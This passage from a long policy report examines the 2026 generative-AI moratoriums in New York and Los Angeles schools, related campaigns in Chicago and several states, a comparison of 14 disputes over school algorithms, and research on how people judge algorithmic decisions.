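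Korea continued to promote AI after the change of government. In February 2026 the presidential AI committee published its national plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), which aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The plan's twelve strategic areas include industry, defence, public services, and training and attracting AI specialists, but none is specifically about schools. Korean pupils may still use AI textbooks if their schools choose to pay for them, whereas New York and Los Angeles announced moratoriums in September 2026 that require many pupils to stop using generative AI altogether.

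## The 2026 campaigns against generative AI in New York and Los Angeles schools

In September 2026, New York and Los Angeles announced moratoriums in a second attempt to keep chatbots away from pupils, after their short-lived ChatGPT bans.

### The ChatGPT bans of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in autumn 2022, and teachers soon saw that it could do much of the homework they set. Los Angeles and New York blocked it, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed, as Mills Rodrigo recounts. By May 2023 David Banks, then New York's schools chancellor, was ready to embrace it. Gioino (2026), in *Mamdani to New York City kids*, quotes him as saying that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked AI's potential to help students and teachers. He added that students would need to understand the technology at work. By August the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, was considering looser rules.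 The district later let pupils aged 13 and over use approved tools after a lesson on "digital citizenship".

School officials seem to have started these bans without a campaign asking for them, so they could drop the bans without disappointing any organized group. Loosening the 2026 rules will be harder, and Mills Rodrigo expects organized opposition if either city does so.

### New York from March to September 2026

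Samuels became New York's chancellor in January 2026. On 24 March his department published draft guidance that sorted uses of AI by risk in a traffic-light system. New York City Public Schools (2026) recommended AI for brainstorming, scheduling, formatting documents and drafting routine messages. It prohibited AI for grading, counseling, monitoring behavior and planning support for disabled pupils. Most of this concerned staff. The draft covered pupils' own use only briefly and put it under the yellow light, which in practice left the decision to each teacher. The public had until 8 May to comment.

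The draft had influential supporters. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, endorsed its protections for pupils. Gregory Faulkner, who chairs the 22-member panel that votes on new schools, praised the chancellor's willingness to listen. The department said it had spent a year on the draft with an internal task force, a privacy working group and an advisory council that included industry leaders.

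Leonie Haimson, who had fought inBloom, described that process differently. In Class Size Matters' *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall for a Moratorium* (2026), she said the council consisted mainly of education officials and software vendors. An earlier chancellor had appointed her to an AI working group. She said officials had repeatedly promised its members a chance to comment before publication but never gave them one.

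At the City Hall rally on 16 April, parents and children delivered a petition with nearly 2,000 signatures for a two-year moratorium, along with a national letter asking for a five-year one. Mamdani had said publicly that he did not use AI, and Alma, an eight-year-old from Brooklyn, asked why he was trying to make her and her friends use it.

On 27 April Samuels halted plans for an AI-focused high school in Manhattan, two days before the panel's vote. Next Generation Technology High School would have opened with about 100 pupils and grown to about 450. Samuels said some families supported it and many had applied. Faulkner had praised the draft guidance a month earlier, but he told the New York Times that he did not think any panel member would have voted for the school (reprinted in The Star as *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash*). He would have opposed it anyway because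 it selected its pupils. Samuels withdrew an unpopular plan to close and move schools on the Upper West Side at the same time, so he may also have wanted to end several disputes.

The city received about 6,500 comments on the draft. Among the first 6,000-plus that officials counted, 48 percent came from educators and 42 percent from parents. After the comment period closed, Samuels told an audience at Bank Street College of Education, "We missed the mark." Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* reported that he was looking closely at restrictions for the youngest children, particularly those aged three to five. By then the petition had more than 3,000 signatures.

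In June a majority of the City Council signed a letter asking for an immediate two-year pause. The department put its guidance on hold and, over the summer, paused software purchases. On 2 September, days before term began, Mamdani and Samuels announced the one-year moratorium, which covers preschool classes for two-year-olds through 8th grade.

The case that public pressure changed the policy is much stronger in New York than in South Korea. The city had no change of government in those five months, and the same chancellor published both the permissive draft and the ban. He said the public's reaction had changed his mind. The campaigners also had unusual influence over this mayor, and one with different allies might have waited longer. Two of the groups in their coalition belong to the Democratic Socialists of America, his own political organization, and several speakers at the rally accused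 him of breaking campaign promises.

### Who was in the coalition

The AI Moratorium Coalition began in autumn 2025 and had eleven member groups by April. Haimson's involvement linked it directly to the campaign against inBloom. Kelly Clancy, a mother who sits on a local education council, had started one of the groups, Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces. Other members campaigned on racial justice, school funding, distraction in class or the climate. Climate Families NYC, for example, objected to the AI industry's pollution and water use. As with inBloom, people opposed the same product for different reasons.

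Teachers were split. The president of the United Federation of Teachers had endorsed the March draft, but MORE, a rank-and-file caucus within the union, belonged to the coalition. Martina Meijer, an elementary teacher in the caucus, argued that pupils need strong reading and math skills, confidence in their own opinions and smaller classes, none of which AI provides. Randi Weingarten, who leads the UFT's national parent union, had long promoted AI as a tool for teachers. The day after Samuels spoke at Bank Street, she called for a ban on pupils' use of AI in elementary schools, and in September she supported the moratorium.

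Fairplay, a children's advocacy group in Boston, organized the national letter, which more than 250 organizations and experts signed. Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) argues that chatbots do children's thinking for them, give them false information, collect their data and weaken their relationships with teachers. It also says that some schools gave pupils AI products without telling their parents, and that some parents who asked to opt out were refused or faced retaliation. Parents had been angry for the same reason when New York refused to let them opt out of inBloom.

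Phone bans gave the campaigners an example of schools successfully removing a technology. Los Angeles voted in 2024 to ban phones throughout the school day, and New York State passed its own restrictions in 2025. Education Week (2026) reported that by spring 2026 at least 37 states and the District of Columbia required districts to restrict phones. Haimson said that schools had taken more than ten years to ban phones and should not waste another ten. State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former mathematics teacher, made a similar argument at the mayor's announcement. Samuels reported that pupils were talking to one another much more in the cafeteria since the phone ban. But generative AI is harder for a teacher to see than a phone on a desk, because it is often a feature inside software that pupils have to use for other reasons.

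### Anger and distrust

Samuels told the Bank Street audience that when he took office, his department had assumed that AI was here and that schools needed to work out how to use it. He thought people were afraid of the technology, but as he heard from families, he concluded that they were mostly angry, and that they distrusted institutions, education-technology companies and the department's security. He admitted that officials had not shown that they "were worthy of being trusted to protect young people".

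If he was right, New York lacked legitimacy in 2026, and better information, such as a more detailed traffic light, would not have been enough. Officials can reassure a frightened parent by explaining what a program does and who can see the data, but a parent who distrusts the officials will discount the explanation. City officials had met the same difficulty at the inBloom town hall in 2013.

The department had given parents some reason for distrust. Lincoln Restler, a council member, said he had received dozens of complaints about a program that taught children to read by having them talk to an AI. He said the parents, teachers and principal at the school did not want it, but a small group in the department kept pushing for it. At the September announcement, a reporter pointed out that earlier in the summer the city had not had a list of the AI products in its schools.

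Samuels's account is more believable because it was also unflattering to his own department. But he was summing up thousands of comments from people who had chosen to write, and much of the campaign was about the technology itself, which people feared would harm children's thinking. According to Brookings' *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach* (2026), 83 percent of parents believe that children need to learn to think critically without relying on AI, and even a trustworthy department would have had to answer them.

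### What New York's rules forbid and allow

The policy covers generative AI that pupils use directly. It bars software with such features up to 8th grade and bans companion chatbots, which imitate a friend, in every grade. High-school pupils must complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases and its risks to privacy. They may use AI tools under supervision in career courses, and any high school may apply to join one of five pilots: Quill, Playlab, Edia, Brisk Teaching and Intel AI-Ready Schools. New York City Public Schools expects weekly use to range from 15 minutes for Quill to 45 minutes for Playlab. Each pupil may take part in only one pilot.

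The policy also bars individual screen time through 2nd grade, and the city recommends at most 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8.

Staff kept most of their freedom to use AI. Teachers may use approved AI to plan lessons and do administrative work, but not to grade pupils, monitor their behavior or decide who is promoted or graduates. The March draft already included those limits, which would rule out a city version of England's grading formula if it used AI. Few campaigners seem to have noticed, because they were campaigning against chatbots.

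The coalition called the result a step in the right direction, but it had asked for a ban that lasted two years instead of one and included high schools. Meijer argued that teenagers are especially vulnerable because some turn to chatbots for emotional support. The coalition also objected to the pilots, the loose rules for staff and the lack of measures for judging the programs. When asked why he had chosen one year, Mamdani said the city would study the results and then extend or amend the policy (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). He compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use but a 16-year-old can learn to use safely.

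Mamdani also said that the city would discontinue more than 38 programs or disable their AI features, but did not name them. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) published the list on 23 October, after more than a month of requests. It included widely used reading and mathematics courses and a chatbot that the education department had built itself. Several companies said that their products contained no AI of the forbidden kind and that they did not know why they were listed. A few had switched off the AI and received permission to continue. The department had again made decisions about classroom software without telling the people who used it, a mistake campaigners had criticized in the spring.

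Mayor Mamdani said that the city's approval criteria covered whether tools work, but according to the city's policy page, the review currently checks only data privacy and security. The department is committed to adding instructional effectiveness, bias and equity later.

### Los Angeles: a ban that surprised the school board

Los Angeles parents first organized against screens in general. The Star's *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks* (2026) describes families who had kept screens out of their homes and then found their kindergartners using school devices. Some children were playing video games in class. An AI app that was supposed to draw Pippi Longstocking for a fourth-grade assignment produced sexualized images. The parents formed Schools Beyond Screens in 2025.

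The district had also launched Ed, an AI assistant for pupils, in March 2024 and then shut it down after the company that built it went bankrupt and a whistleblower raised concerns about pupils' data. The superintendent later resigned amid a federal investigation into a failed chatbot contract, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board candidates sign pledge to ban AI use in schools* (2026).

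In June 2026 the Los Angeles school board voted unanimously to keep pupils off screens until 2nd grade and to limit their screen time after that. The resolution set no rules on AI but created a committee to recommend some. At the committee's first meeting, on 2 September, administrators told members that pupils could no longer use generative AI on district devices. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that senior staff acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the June vote. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, had believed that the previous year's policy still applied. Another member, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the ban but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board".

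Parents had come to demand a moratorium but had to rewrite their speeches while waiting at the podium. "Perhaps our work here is done," said Bridie Lee, a leader of Schools Beyond Screens.

| | New York | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Mayor and chancellor | Senior administrators, without a board vote |
| Pupils affected | Nearly 600,000, up to 8th grade | About 378,000, in all grades |
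| High schools | AI lessons, career courses and five pilots | No access on district devices |
| Staff | May plan lessons with AI but not grade with it | May use AI on district devices |
| Next step | Advisory group reports in April 2027 | Committee advises the board by the end of the school year |

The district enforces its ban with Lightspeed, a program that blocks every website or app in its "AI tool" category. The filter also applies when a pupil signs in to a school account on a personal device. Otherwise, Dale found no rule or mechanism to stop pupils from using AI for schoolwork on their own devices.

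The Los Angeles ban is stricter than New York's but may be easier to undo. Administrators introduced it without a vote, so they could presumably end it without one. Gonez said she did not expect the pause to last forever. The parents' influence was less direct than in New York. They had won the June vote on screens, and staff then extended the policy to AI, perhaps partly because New York was about to act. Nobody in charge has said that the campaign for an AI ban caused the moratorium.

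### The case against the moratoriums

Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools who now runs an education program at the Aspen Institute, raised two objections. She accepted that much school software is "junk" and worried about how companies use pupils' data. But she told Axios, in *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, that technology has many benefits for pupils with special needs and those learning English. She also argued that pupils whose schools avoid AI will fall behind those at richer schools that teach them to use it well.

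New York's policy largely addresses the first point. It exempts any technology in a disabled pupil's official support plan. Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, gave the example of software that lets a pupil with severe cerebral palsy type with eye movements. English learners may keep the tools they need, including a translation app the department developed. Borderline products remain a problem, since some translation and read-aloud apps now use generative AI, and a teacher may not know whether a particular pupil qualifies for an exemption.

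People disagree more about the skills argument. The heads of Microsoft, IBM and more than 200 other companies signed a letter calling for compulsory computer science and AI classes in American high schools. Julie Samuels, who leads the industry group Tech:NYC, welcomed the city's policy but wanted high-school pupils in career courses to have more than an hour a week with AI. These companies would gain future customers from such training, but they may still be right about jobs. New York still teaches older pupils about AI, so the dispute there concerns children under about 14. A nine-year-old who waits a few years can still learn to use a chatbot, and chatbots will have changed a great deal by then. The skills objection is stronger against Los Angeles, whose ban includes pupils about to leave school.

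Dan Weisberg, formerly second-in-command of New York's school system, argued that AI could save teachers time by identifying pupils who are far behind, diagnosing what they need and designing lessons to help them catch up. Teachers can still use AI for some of this under the new rules, which restrict pupils rather than staff.

Neither city has a good answer to AI use at home. When a reporter asked how teachers could deal with pupils who cheat at home, Samuels promised support for teachers and more conversations with parents. A ban on school devices probably helps least with cheating on homework, the problem that worried teachers in 2023, because children can use a chatbot on a phone after school.

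Blocking AI, even inside schools, has become harder since 2023, when a district could block one website. Klein (2026) explains in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that generative AI is now part of graphics tools, some predictive text and Google Search, which shows an AI summary above its results by default. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that turning it off for a whole school might be impossible. Los Angeles began by telling pupils not to interact with the summaries, a weak remedy because pupils could still read them. Clancy called it "a lazy argument" that schools should not try because AI is everywhere. She expected restrictions to push companies to remove the worst features.

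Meanwhile, Google added a Gemini tab, on by default, in schools that already let pupils use its Gemini chatbot. Several administrators learned about the tab only afterwards, according to Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. Plymouth, a district in Ohio, turned Gemini off because most of its teachers had no training in it. Users also cannot turn off the AI features in Google Search, according to PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*. Some schools therefore have AI that neither parents nor administrators chose, and a moratorium gives a district a reason to look for such AI.

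### What research has found about AI and learning

Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing benefits for elementary or middle-school pupils, apart from company-sponsored research. Axios described the evidence as mixed. Some studies have found that personalized AI tutors improve learning, while others have linked writing essays with AI to weaker critical thinking. The results depend heavily on what the AI does and how old the pupils are.

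Fairplay's letter goes further and states that pupils who study with chatbots do worse on tests than those who study without them, even if the chatbot is programmed not to give answers. One of its two sources is a news article about a trial in Turkey, in which University of Pennsylvania researchers had nearly 1,000 high-school pupils practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. On a later test without AI, the pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the books-and-notes group, and those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as that group. The trial therefore supports keeping ordinary chatbots out of practice sessions, but it does not support the letter's claim about chatbots that withhold answers. It also found no clear improvement in test scores from using them.

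The largest recent experience comes from Estonia, which gave pupils in grades 11 and 12 a special version of ChatGPT in the 2025-26 school year. OpenAI and Estonian education experts designed it to prompt reasoning rather than simply supply answers. According to Brookings's summary of the first-year surveys, teachers saved an average of 1.8 hours a week on administration, and 44 percent said the tool had helped them spend less time delivering facts and more on critical thinking. But 73.4 percent agreed that pupils could produce high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it. Pupils were unenthusiastic, giving the tool a net promoter score of −27.5 (the percentage who would strongly recommend it minus the percentage who would not). Many said they now asked the AI before their teachers, and some worried that they were getting less practice communicating and solving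 problems together.

These are opinions. Brookings reports no test scores and no comparison with pupils who lacked the tool. Even before 2022, teachers could probably have said that some pupils handed in work they could not explain. The Estonian pupils were also about 17 or 18, so their experience is relevant mainly to New York's high schools, where the city still allows some AI, and much less to the younger children the city has barred from using AI.

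American teachers are also worried about AI. In an NPR/Ipsos poll reported by Axios, 55 percent said students mostly use it as a shortcut to avoid work, 54 percent said it makes critical thinking harder to build, and 57 percent said it makes it harder to judge what students know. More than half said their school had given them no guidance. Because teachers see students' work, they can tell better than most people whether AI makes it harder to judge what students know, but they have no direct way to measure its effect on critical thinking.

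Shael Polakow-Suransky, the president of Bank Street College and a former deputy chancellor, described a Bronx class that was learning to turn fractions into decimals with an AI tutor. Many pupils eventually got the right answers, but few seemed to understand the idea, and the teacher was too busy with technical problems to spend much time with any one pupil. Pupils and parents had said similar things about Summit.

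The moratorium year may not produce much conclusive evidence about how AI affects pupils. New York is planning only a "limited" evaluation of its five high-school pilots. Every pupil up to 8th grade stopped using AI at once, so the city's schools have no similar group still using it for comparison. The city could have let some elementary schools continue under supervision, or assigned programs to schools at random, but parents who called their children guinea pigs would have strongly opposed either approach.

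### Chicago and the states by December 2026

Campaigners in Chicago used the November 2026 election, in which the city chose all 21 members of its school board by popular vote for the first time. Illinois Families for Public Schools, a parents' advocacy group, asked every candidate to promise a three-year moratorium on generative AI, limits on screens, a chief privacy officer and a ban on collecting face scans, fingerprints and voice recordings. By the start of September, 23 of the 45 candidates had signed. The group's scorecard before the vote, *CPS Board Candidates*, listed 24 signatures, one refusal and 21 candidates who had not answered.

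Even some supporters had doubts. Debby Pope, a retired teacher on the board, signed but worried that an outright ban would make it harder to teach children about a technology they already use. Ellen Rosenfeld shared many of the concerns but would not commit herself for years, and was unsure whether the board had the power to impose such a policy. The group claimed an early success because the district had shelved a plan to give high-school pupils Gemini. Officials replied that they had considered the idea only briefly and dropped it in May after hearing from teachers.

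Hilario Dominguez, who had signed, lost the race for board president to Jessica Biggs. Chalkbeat's *Chicago just voted for its first elected school board* (2026) reported that groups favoring school choice were on course for a thin majority, which would reduce the teachers' union's influence. Biggs had the support of another union and more than $1 million from a billionaire donor. Because so much money and so many other disputes were involved, we can't infer much about voters' views on AI from the result.

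The old board's record is a better test of the pledge's effect. Twelve of its 21 members, a majority, had signed by the end of August, according to Illinois Families for Public Schools' *Comments at the Aug. 27th Chicago Board of Education meeting*, but there was still no word of a moratorium in early December. Kelleher (2026), in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens*, reports that at a committee meeting on 3 December the district instead promised to filter AI summaries out of Google Search, as Los Angeles had already done. Its technology chief said staff would test the filters for a week before using them in every school, and that the district was also looking at other search engines. The new board will inherit the question when mayoral control of the schools ends on 15 January 2027.

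State governments have mostly been slower than the two big cities. An exception is Utah, a conservative state, which in spring 2026 passed one of the first state laws limiting pupils' use of AI and screens. An audit there had found that half of the education-technology tools examined did not comply with agreements on pupils' data. Like New York City's policy, Utah's law makes exceptions for disabled pupils, English learners and career courses. In New York, Assembly Member Robert Carroll has a statewide bill that he described as very similar to the city's policy. Ohio requires every district to have an AI policy but leaves the content to the district, and Illinois has issued non-binding guidance.

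The federal government has encouraged AI in schools, and in April 2025 President Trump signed an order to expand AI training for pupils and teachers. In August 2026 the US education department warned against confusing classroom software with consumer technology, but acknowledged that limits on devices are a local decision, K-12 Dive reported. Both cities will have to make that decision again within months. New York's advisory group, which includes parents, pupils, union representatives and campaigners, is due to report in April 2027, when the Los Angeles committee holds its last scheduled meeting.

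## What set off the revolts, what made them win and how institutions responded

England's government gave in in 2020, just after a formula had caused thousands of students to miss university places. New York and Los Angeles restricted AI in September 2026, although their pupils had not lost university places because of a chatbot. Both campaigns won, so a win does not depend on the kind of loss that made the English revolt famous. Comparing the cases on one list of conditions gives a better idea of why campaigns win.

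### The cases compared

The table shows whether eight conditions that might explain the outcome were present in each of 14 disputes. "Yes" means the condition held when the institution decided, "part" means it held to some extent, and a question mark means published accounts leave it unclear. A visible loss is one that particular people could already point to, such as a lowered grade. Benefit refers to pupils and families, not officials. A sponsor counts as distrusted if campaigners already objected to it for other reasons. An election counts as near if, within about a year, voters would choose someone with power over the system. A fallback counts as ready if the institution could return to it at once without extra money.

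| Case | Visible loss | No opt-out | No shown benefit | Distrusted sponsor | Left and right opposed | One veto point | Election near | Fallback ready | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inBloom, New York | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Win |
| Summit, Cheshire | Part | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | Win |
| Scottish grades | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Win |
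| English grades | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Win |
| Essay marking, Australia | No | ? | Part | ? | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | Win |
| AI textbooks, South Korea | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Win |
| Generative AI, New York | No | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Win |
| Generative AI, Los Angeles | Part | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | Win |
| Summit, Wellington | Part | ? | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | Stayed |
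| IB grades | Yes | Yes | Part | No | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Stayed, some grades raised |
| Irish grades | Part | Yes | Part | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Stayed |
| Essay marking, Texas | No | Yes | Part | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Part | Stayed |
| Exam monitoring, universities | Part | Part | Part | Yes | ? | No | No | No | Mostly stayed |
| PowerSchool after the breach | Part | Yes | No | ? | ? | No | No | No | Stayed |

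In all eight revolts that won, one person or body could stop the system and the institution had something to fall back on. Neither condition held for exam monitoring during the pandemic or for PowerSchool, and both systems lasted. Both conditions also held in Wellington, Ireland and the IB, but their systems survived. The two conditions seem to make a win possible but don't guarantee it.

A missing opt-out and a missing benefit are nearly as common among the successful revolts, where neither column has a plain "no". Both are also common among the systems that survived, so they do little to distinguish the two groups. PowerSchool is the one system whose users could plainly see its benefit, because schools ran their registers and grades on it.

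Revolts did not need visible losses, prior distrust, an alliance of left and right or an approaching election to win. No identifiable pupil had lost a mark or a place because of inBloom, the Korean textbooks, Australia's essay marking or New York's chatbots. Scottish and English students had few complaints about the exam authorities before results day. Opposition to the textbooks in Korea divided along party lines, and much of New York's 2026 coalition came from the left. England's ministers did not have to face voters for years. Visible losses seem to make institutions give way faster. Scotland gave way in seven days and England in four, while Leonie Haimson campaigned against inBloom for more than two and a half years before New York's legislature acted.

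The table leaves out what whoever held the veto stood to lose by refusing, which may matter more than several of the conditions it includes. The IB's managers could have dropped their formula, but no student or parent could fire them. In Texas, the education commissioner would have had to find extra money every year for human markers, and the courts were on his side. MPs from Gavin Williamson's own party were complaining to him, and restoring the teachers' grades cost nothing, at least that week.

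Wellington is harder to explain because its codes are almost the same as Cheshire's. Cheshire's superintendent had to answer for an obscene photograph, while officials in Wellington could cite a favourable survey of families. A list of conditions can't predict an accident like the photograph, which can decide a small dispute.

The pattern is uncertain for other reasons too. Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, so many different explanations will fit 14 cases. The veto column depends on the size of the unit examined, since Cheshire had a single veto point but Summit across the whole country had none that voters could reach. There is also a risk of calling a fallback "ready" only because an institution used it. The English teachers' grades were ready in a stricter sense, because Ofqual had them in June, two months before anyone needed them.

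### What started the revolts

What starts a campaign can differ from what makes it win. Pupils went to George Square in Glasgow to protest against their results, but a quick reversal was possible because the exam authority had kept the teachers' estimates.

Most of the revolts were set off when many families learned the same thing at once. In Scotland and England this happened on results day, and in New York in 2026 it happened with the draft guidance. Korean parents learned that every school would have to use the new textbooks. Anger at inBloom grew in steps, and two of the largest came when a lawyer for the state wrote that parents had no right to be asked and when an official in Brooklyn disclosed that New York had already sent data. In nearly every case, families learned that somebody had already made a decision about their children and that they could not refuse it. In Cheshire, parents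 organized after administrators refused to move children to classes without Summit.

Harms that reached families one at a time rarely set off a revolt. The PowerSchool thief took far more records than inBloom ever held, but each family got its own notice. The marking errors in Massachusetts affected only a few pupils in any one district.

The revolt against inBloom does not fit the common explanation that people rebel against algorithms because they are inaccurate or secret. Accuracy hardly came into the argument, because inBloom made no judgements about pupils, and its software was open source, so anyone could read the code. Bulger and colleagues even suggest that openness hurt inBloom, because the usual struggles of a new project took place in public while private companies worked unseen. They fear that its end gives other developers a reason to keep their processes closed. Parents did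 object to secrecy, but in the education department. They could not find out which of their children's records New York had uploaded, and reading the code would not have told them.

England's formula was secret until results day, when Ofqual published it in full, and the protests grew over the following four days. Secrecy probably delayed the revolt until students had the most to be angry about. Huy Duong, the father who had forecast the lowered grades, wrote in a comment under Booth's article that if Ofqual had disclosed how it would treat small groups of students, it would never have got the "broad consensus" that its chair later cited. But the IB, which disclosed much less, kept its formula, and so did Texas.

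Inaccuracy did not consistently provoke revolts either. Errors in Ireland's code gave about one student in ten a grade that was too low, but the country stayed fairly calm. By Ofqual's own tests, its formula was about as consistent as ordinary marking, yet English students revolted. They could compare their results with their teachers' grades, which Texas families could not do, and they had no good way to challenge the formula's results. This suggests that errors provoke mainly when people can see the errors and cannot challenge them. Researchers have tested part of that idea.

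### How people judge decisions made by algorithms

People might want an appeal because it corrects mistakes, or because they think they are owed a hearing however good the system is. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, designed an experiment to separate the two reasons. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent), and whether they were independently audited for bias. They also varied in whether applicants received an explanation, could ask for a human from the start, and could have a human look again after a rejection. The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people picked a system.

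| Feature | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Appeal to a human | +15.6 |
| Option of a human from the start | +12.9 |
| Explanation of the decision | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

People did not value an appeal more in systems that made more mistakes, as they should have if they wanted it only to correct mistakes. The test indicates that the value of an appeal changed by less than three points between the lowest error rate and the highest. The value of having the option of a human from the start also changed little, from 28.5 points at a 10 percent error rate to 23.9 points at 30 percent. If anything, it fell, whereas the error-correcting explanation predicts a rise.

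The choices were hypothetical and no feature had a drawback, whereas real appeals take time and often fail. Some participants may also have assumed that appeals would be useless in an error-prone system, which would hide a real wish to correct errors. Job seekers can apply elsewhere, but most pupils don't have that option, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for people without alternatives. Still, a more accurate formula would probably not have satisfied English students who wanted somebody to look at their own work.

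Part of the objection to algorithms is about dignity. *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver* (Chun, De Cremer and colleagues, 2024), a study of evaluation at work, found that people saw bias in algorithmic assessments, but also a lack of respect and of attention to them as individuals. The Glasgow slogan "Judge my work, not my postcode" expresses the same complaint, that a student is being treated as an average of other people.

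Schoolchildren seem to react similarly, though the evidence is thinner. In *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026) asked 250 Chinese seventh-graders to imagine getting 6 out of 10 for a set of mathematics exercises. Some read that their teacher had marked the work, and others that an AI system had. Half of each group were also given a reason for the mark, that they had skipped steps. On a seven-point scale, pupils' acceptance of the mark averaged 4.48 for the teacher and 3.47 for the AI, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Giving the reason widened the gap in fairness ratings, raising the teacher's from 3.17 to 3.99 out of 5 but the AI's only from 2.86 to 3.11.

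The main weakness is that the researchers assigned one whole class to each of the four versions. If one class was fonder of its mathematics teacher, that could have produced much the same results. The pupils were at least judging the same mark for the same work, which is rarely possible in real disputes.

In an Austrian experiment, explaining a rejection helped an AI recruiter more than a human one. In *Rejected by an AI?* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2025), 921 adults imagined an unpleasant job application that ended in rejection. Those who dealt with an AI and got no explanation rated the fairness of the process at 1.70 out of 5. A short explanation, that the successful candidates had long experience in the field, raised this to 2.10, almost the same as the 2.12 for a human recruiter who explained nothing. A human who did explain got 2.32. Explanations helped the AI significantly more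 than the human on two other measures, the fairness of the outcome and the way applicants felt treated. All these ratings are below the middle of the scale, so the process still seemed unfair even with an explanation.

The two experiments had different results on whether an explanation narrows the gap between AI and a human. The Chinese pupils knew their teachers, so a reason from a teacher may have meant more to them. In the Austrian experiment, both the AI and the human were strangers. Schools are usually more like the Chinese setting, so officials who hope to win parents over by explaining a system may be disappointed.

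Telling students how accurate an AI grader is may likewise do little to make them accept its grades. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 155 American students in an introductory programming course. An AI graded short exercises for all of them, but only 81 were told how it had been tested and how often it agreed with people. On a scale from −2 to 2, those students rated its accuracy at 0.90, against 0.59 for the others, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They were no more willing to let it grade them on a test. The exercises were worth only a little extra credit, and both groups were fairly relaxed about the AI, so there may have been little distrust for the information to reduce.

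Self-interest does not explain the preference for human graders. *Humanizing AI Grading* (2026) covers a class whose projects received feedback from both AI and teaching assistants. Sixty percent of the students thought the assistants' feedback was fairer, although the AI had given them higher grades and a majority found its feedback clearer. In *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025), 49 students assessed by AI liked its speed, but none expressed confidence in its fairness.

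Some evidence suggests that people can accept algorithmic judgment. In *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, college students read descriptions of three kinds of assessment and rated AI as slightly fairer than teachers in each, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The choice of evaluator explained only 2 to 8 percent of the variation in ratings, and the students were not being graded themselves. An algorithm also loses most of its disadvantage when a person shares the decision. *Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) found that people accepted decisions by a human with an algorithm as readily as decisions by a human alone.

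People who are not being judged may care more about results. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, asked about 9,000 people to choose who should decide on bank loans or on releasing defendants before trial. Respondents gave the most weight to how well the decisions turned out, measured by unpaid loans or crimes committed, and the least to equal error rates for white and minority applicants. They were looking at the system from outside, much as Ofqual's officials were. Booth reported that Roger Taylor, who had chaired Ofqual, later called the official frame of mind "weak at recognising the experience of the individual".

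### New York's test boycott of 2015

The 14 cases helped to form the pattern, so they cannot also test it. Two earlier American disputes are a better test, although the first is not entirely independent of the 14 cases because it grew out of the same New York school reforms as the fight over inBloom.

New York gave yearly English and mathematics tests to pupils in grades 3 to 8 and used the scores to rate their teachers. According to *No Threat Left Behind* (Karmen, 2015), an article by a campaigner against the tests, Governor Andrew Cuomo then proposed that growth in scores should count for as much as half of a teacher's rating. The proposal gave the opposition an unexpected boost. *About 20 percent of NY students refused to take spring tests* (2015) reported that about 900,000 pupils took the tests that April, that 200,000 refused, and that about 5 percent had refused the year before. The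 state put refusals at a fifth of eligible pupils, according to *New York's Student Opt-Out Rate for Testing Hits 20 Percent* (Ujifusa, 2015).

Refusal rates varied widely within the state. According to Education Next's *New analyses of opt-out movement offer fresh perspectives*, about 30 percent of pupils refused the tests outside New York City and under 2 percent inside it. The state teachers' union supported the boycott, and participation ranged from a majority of pupils in some districts to hardly any in others (Education Next's *Who Opts Out of State Tests?*).

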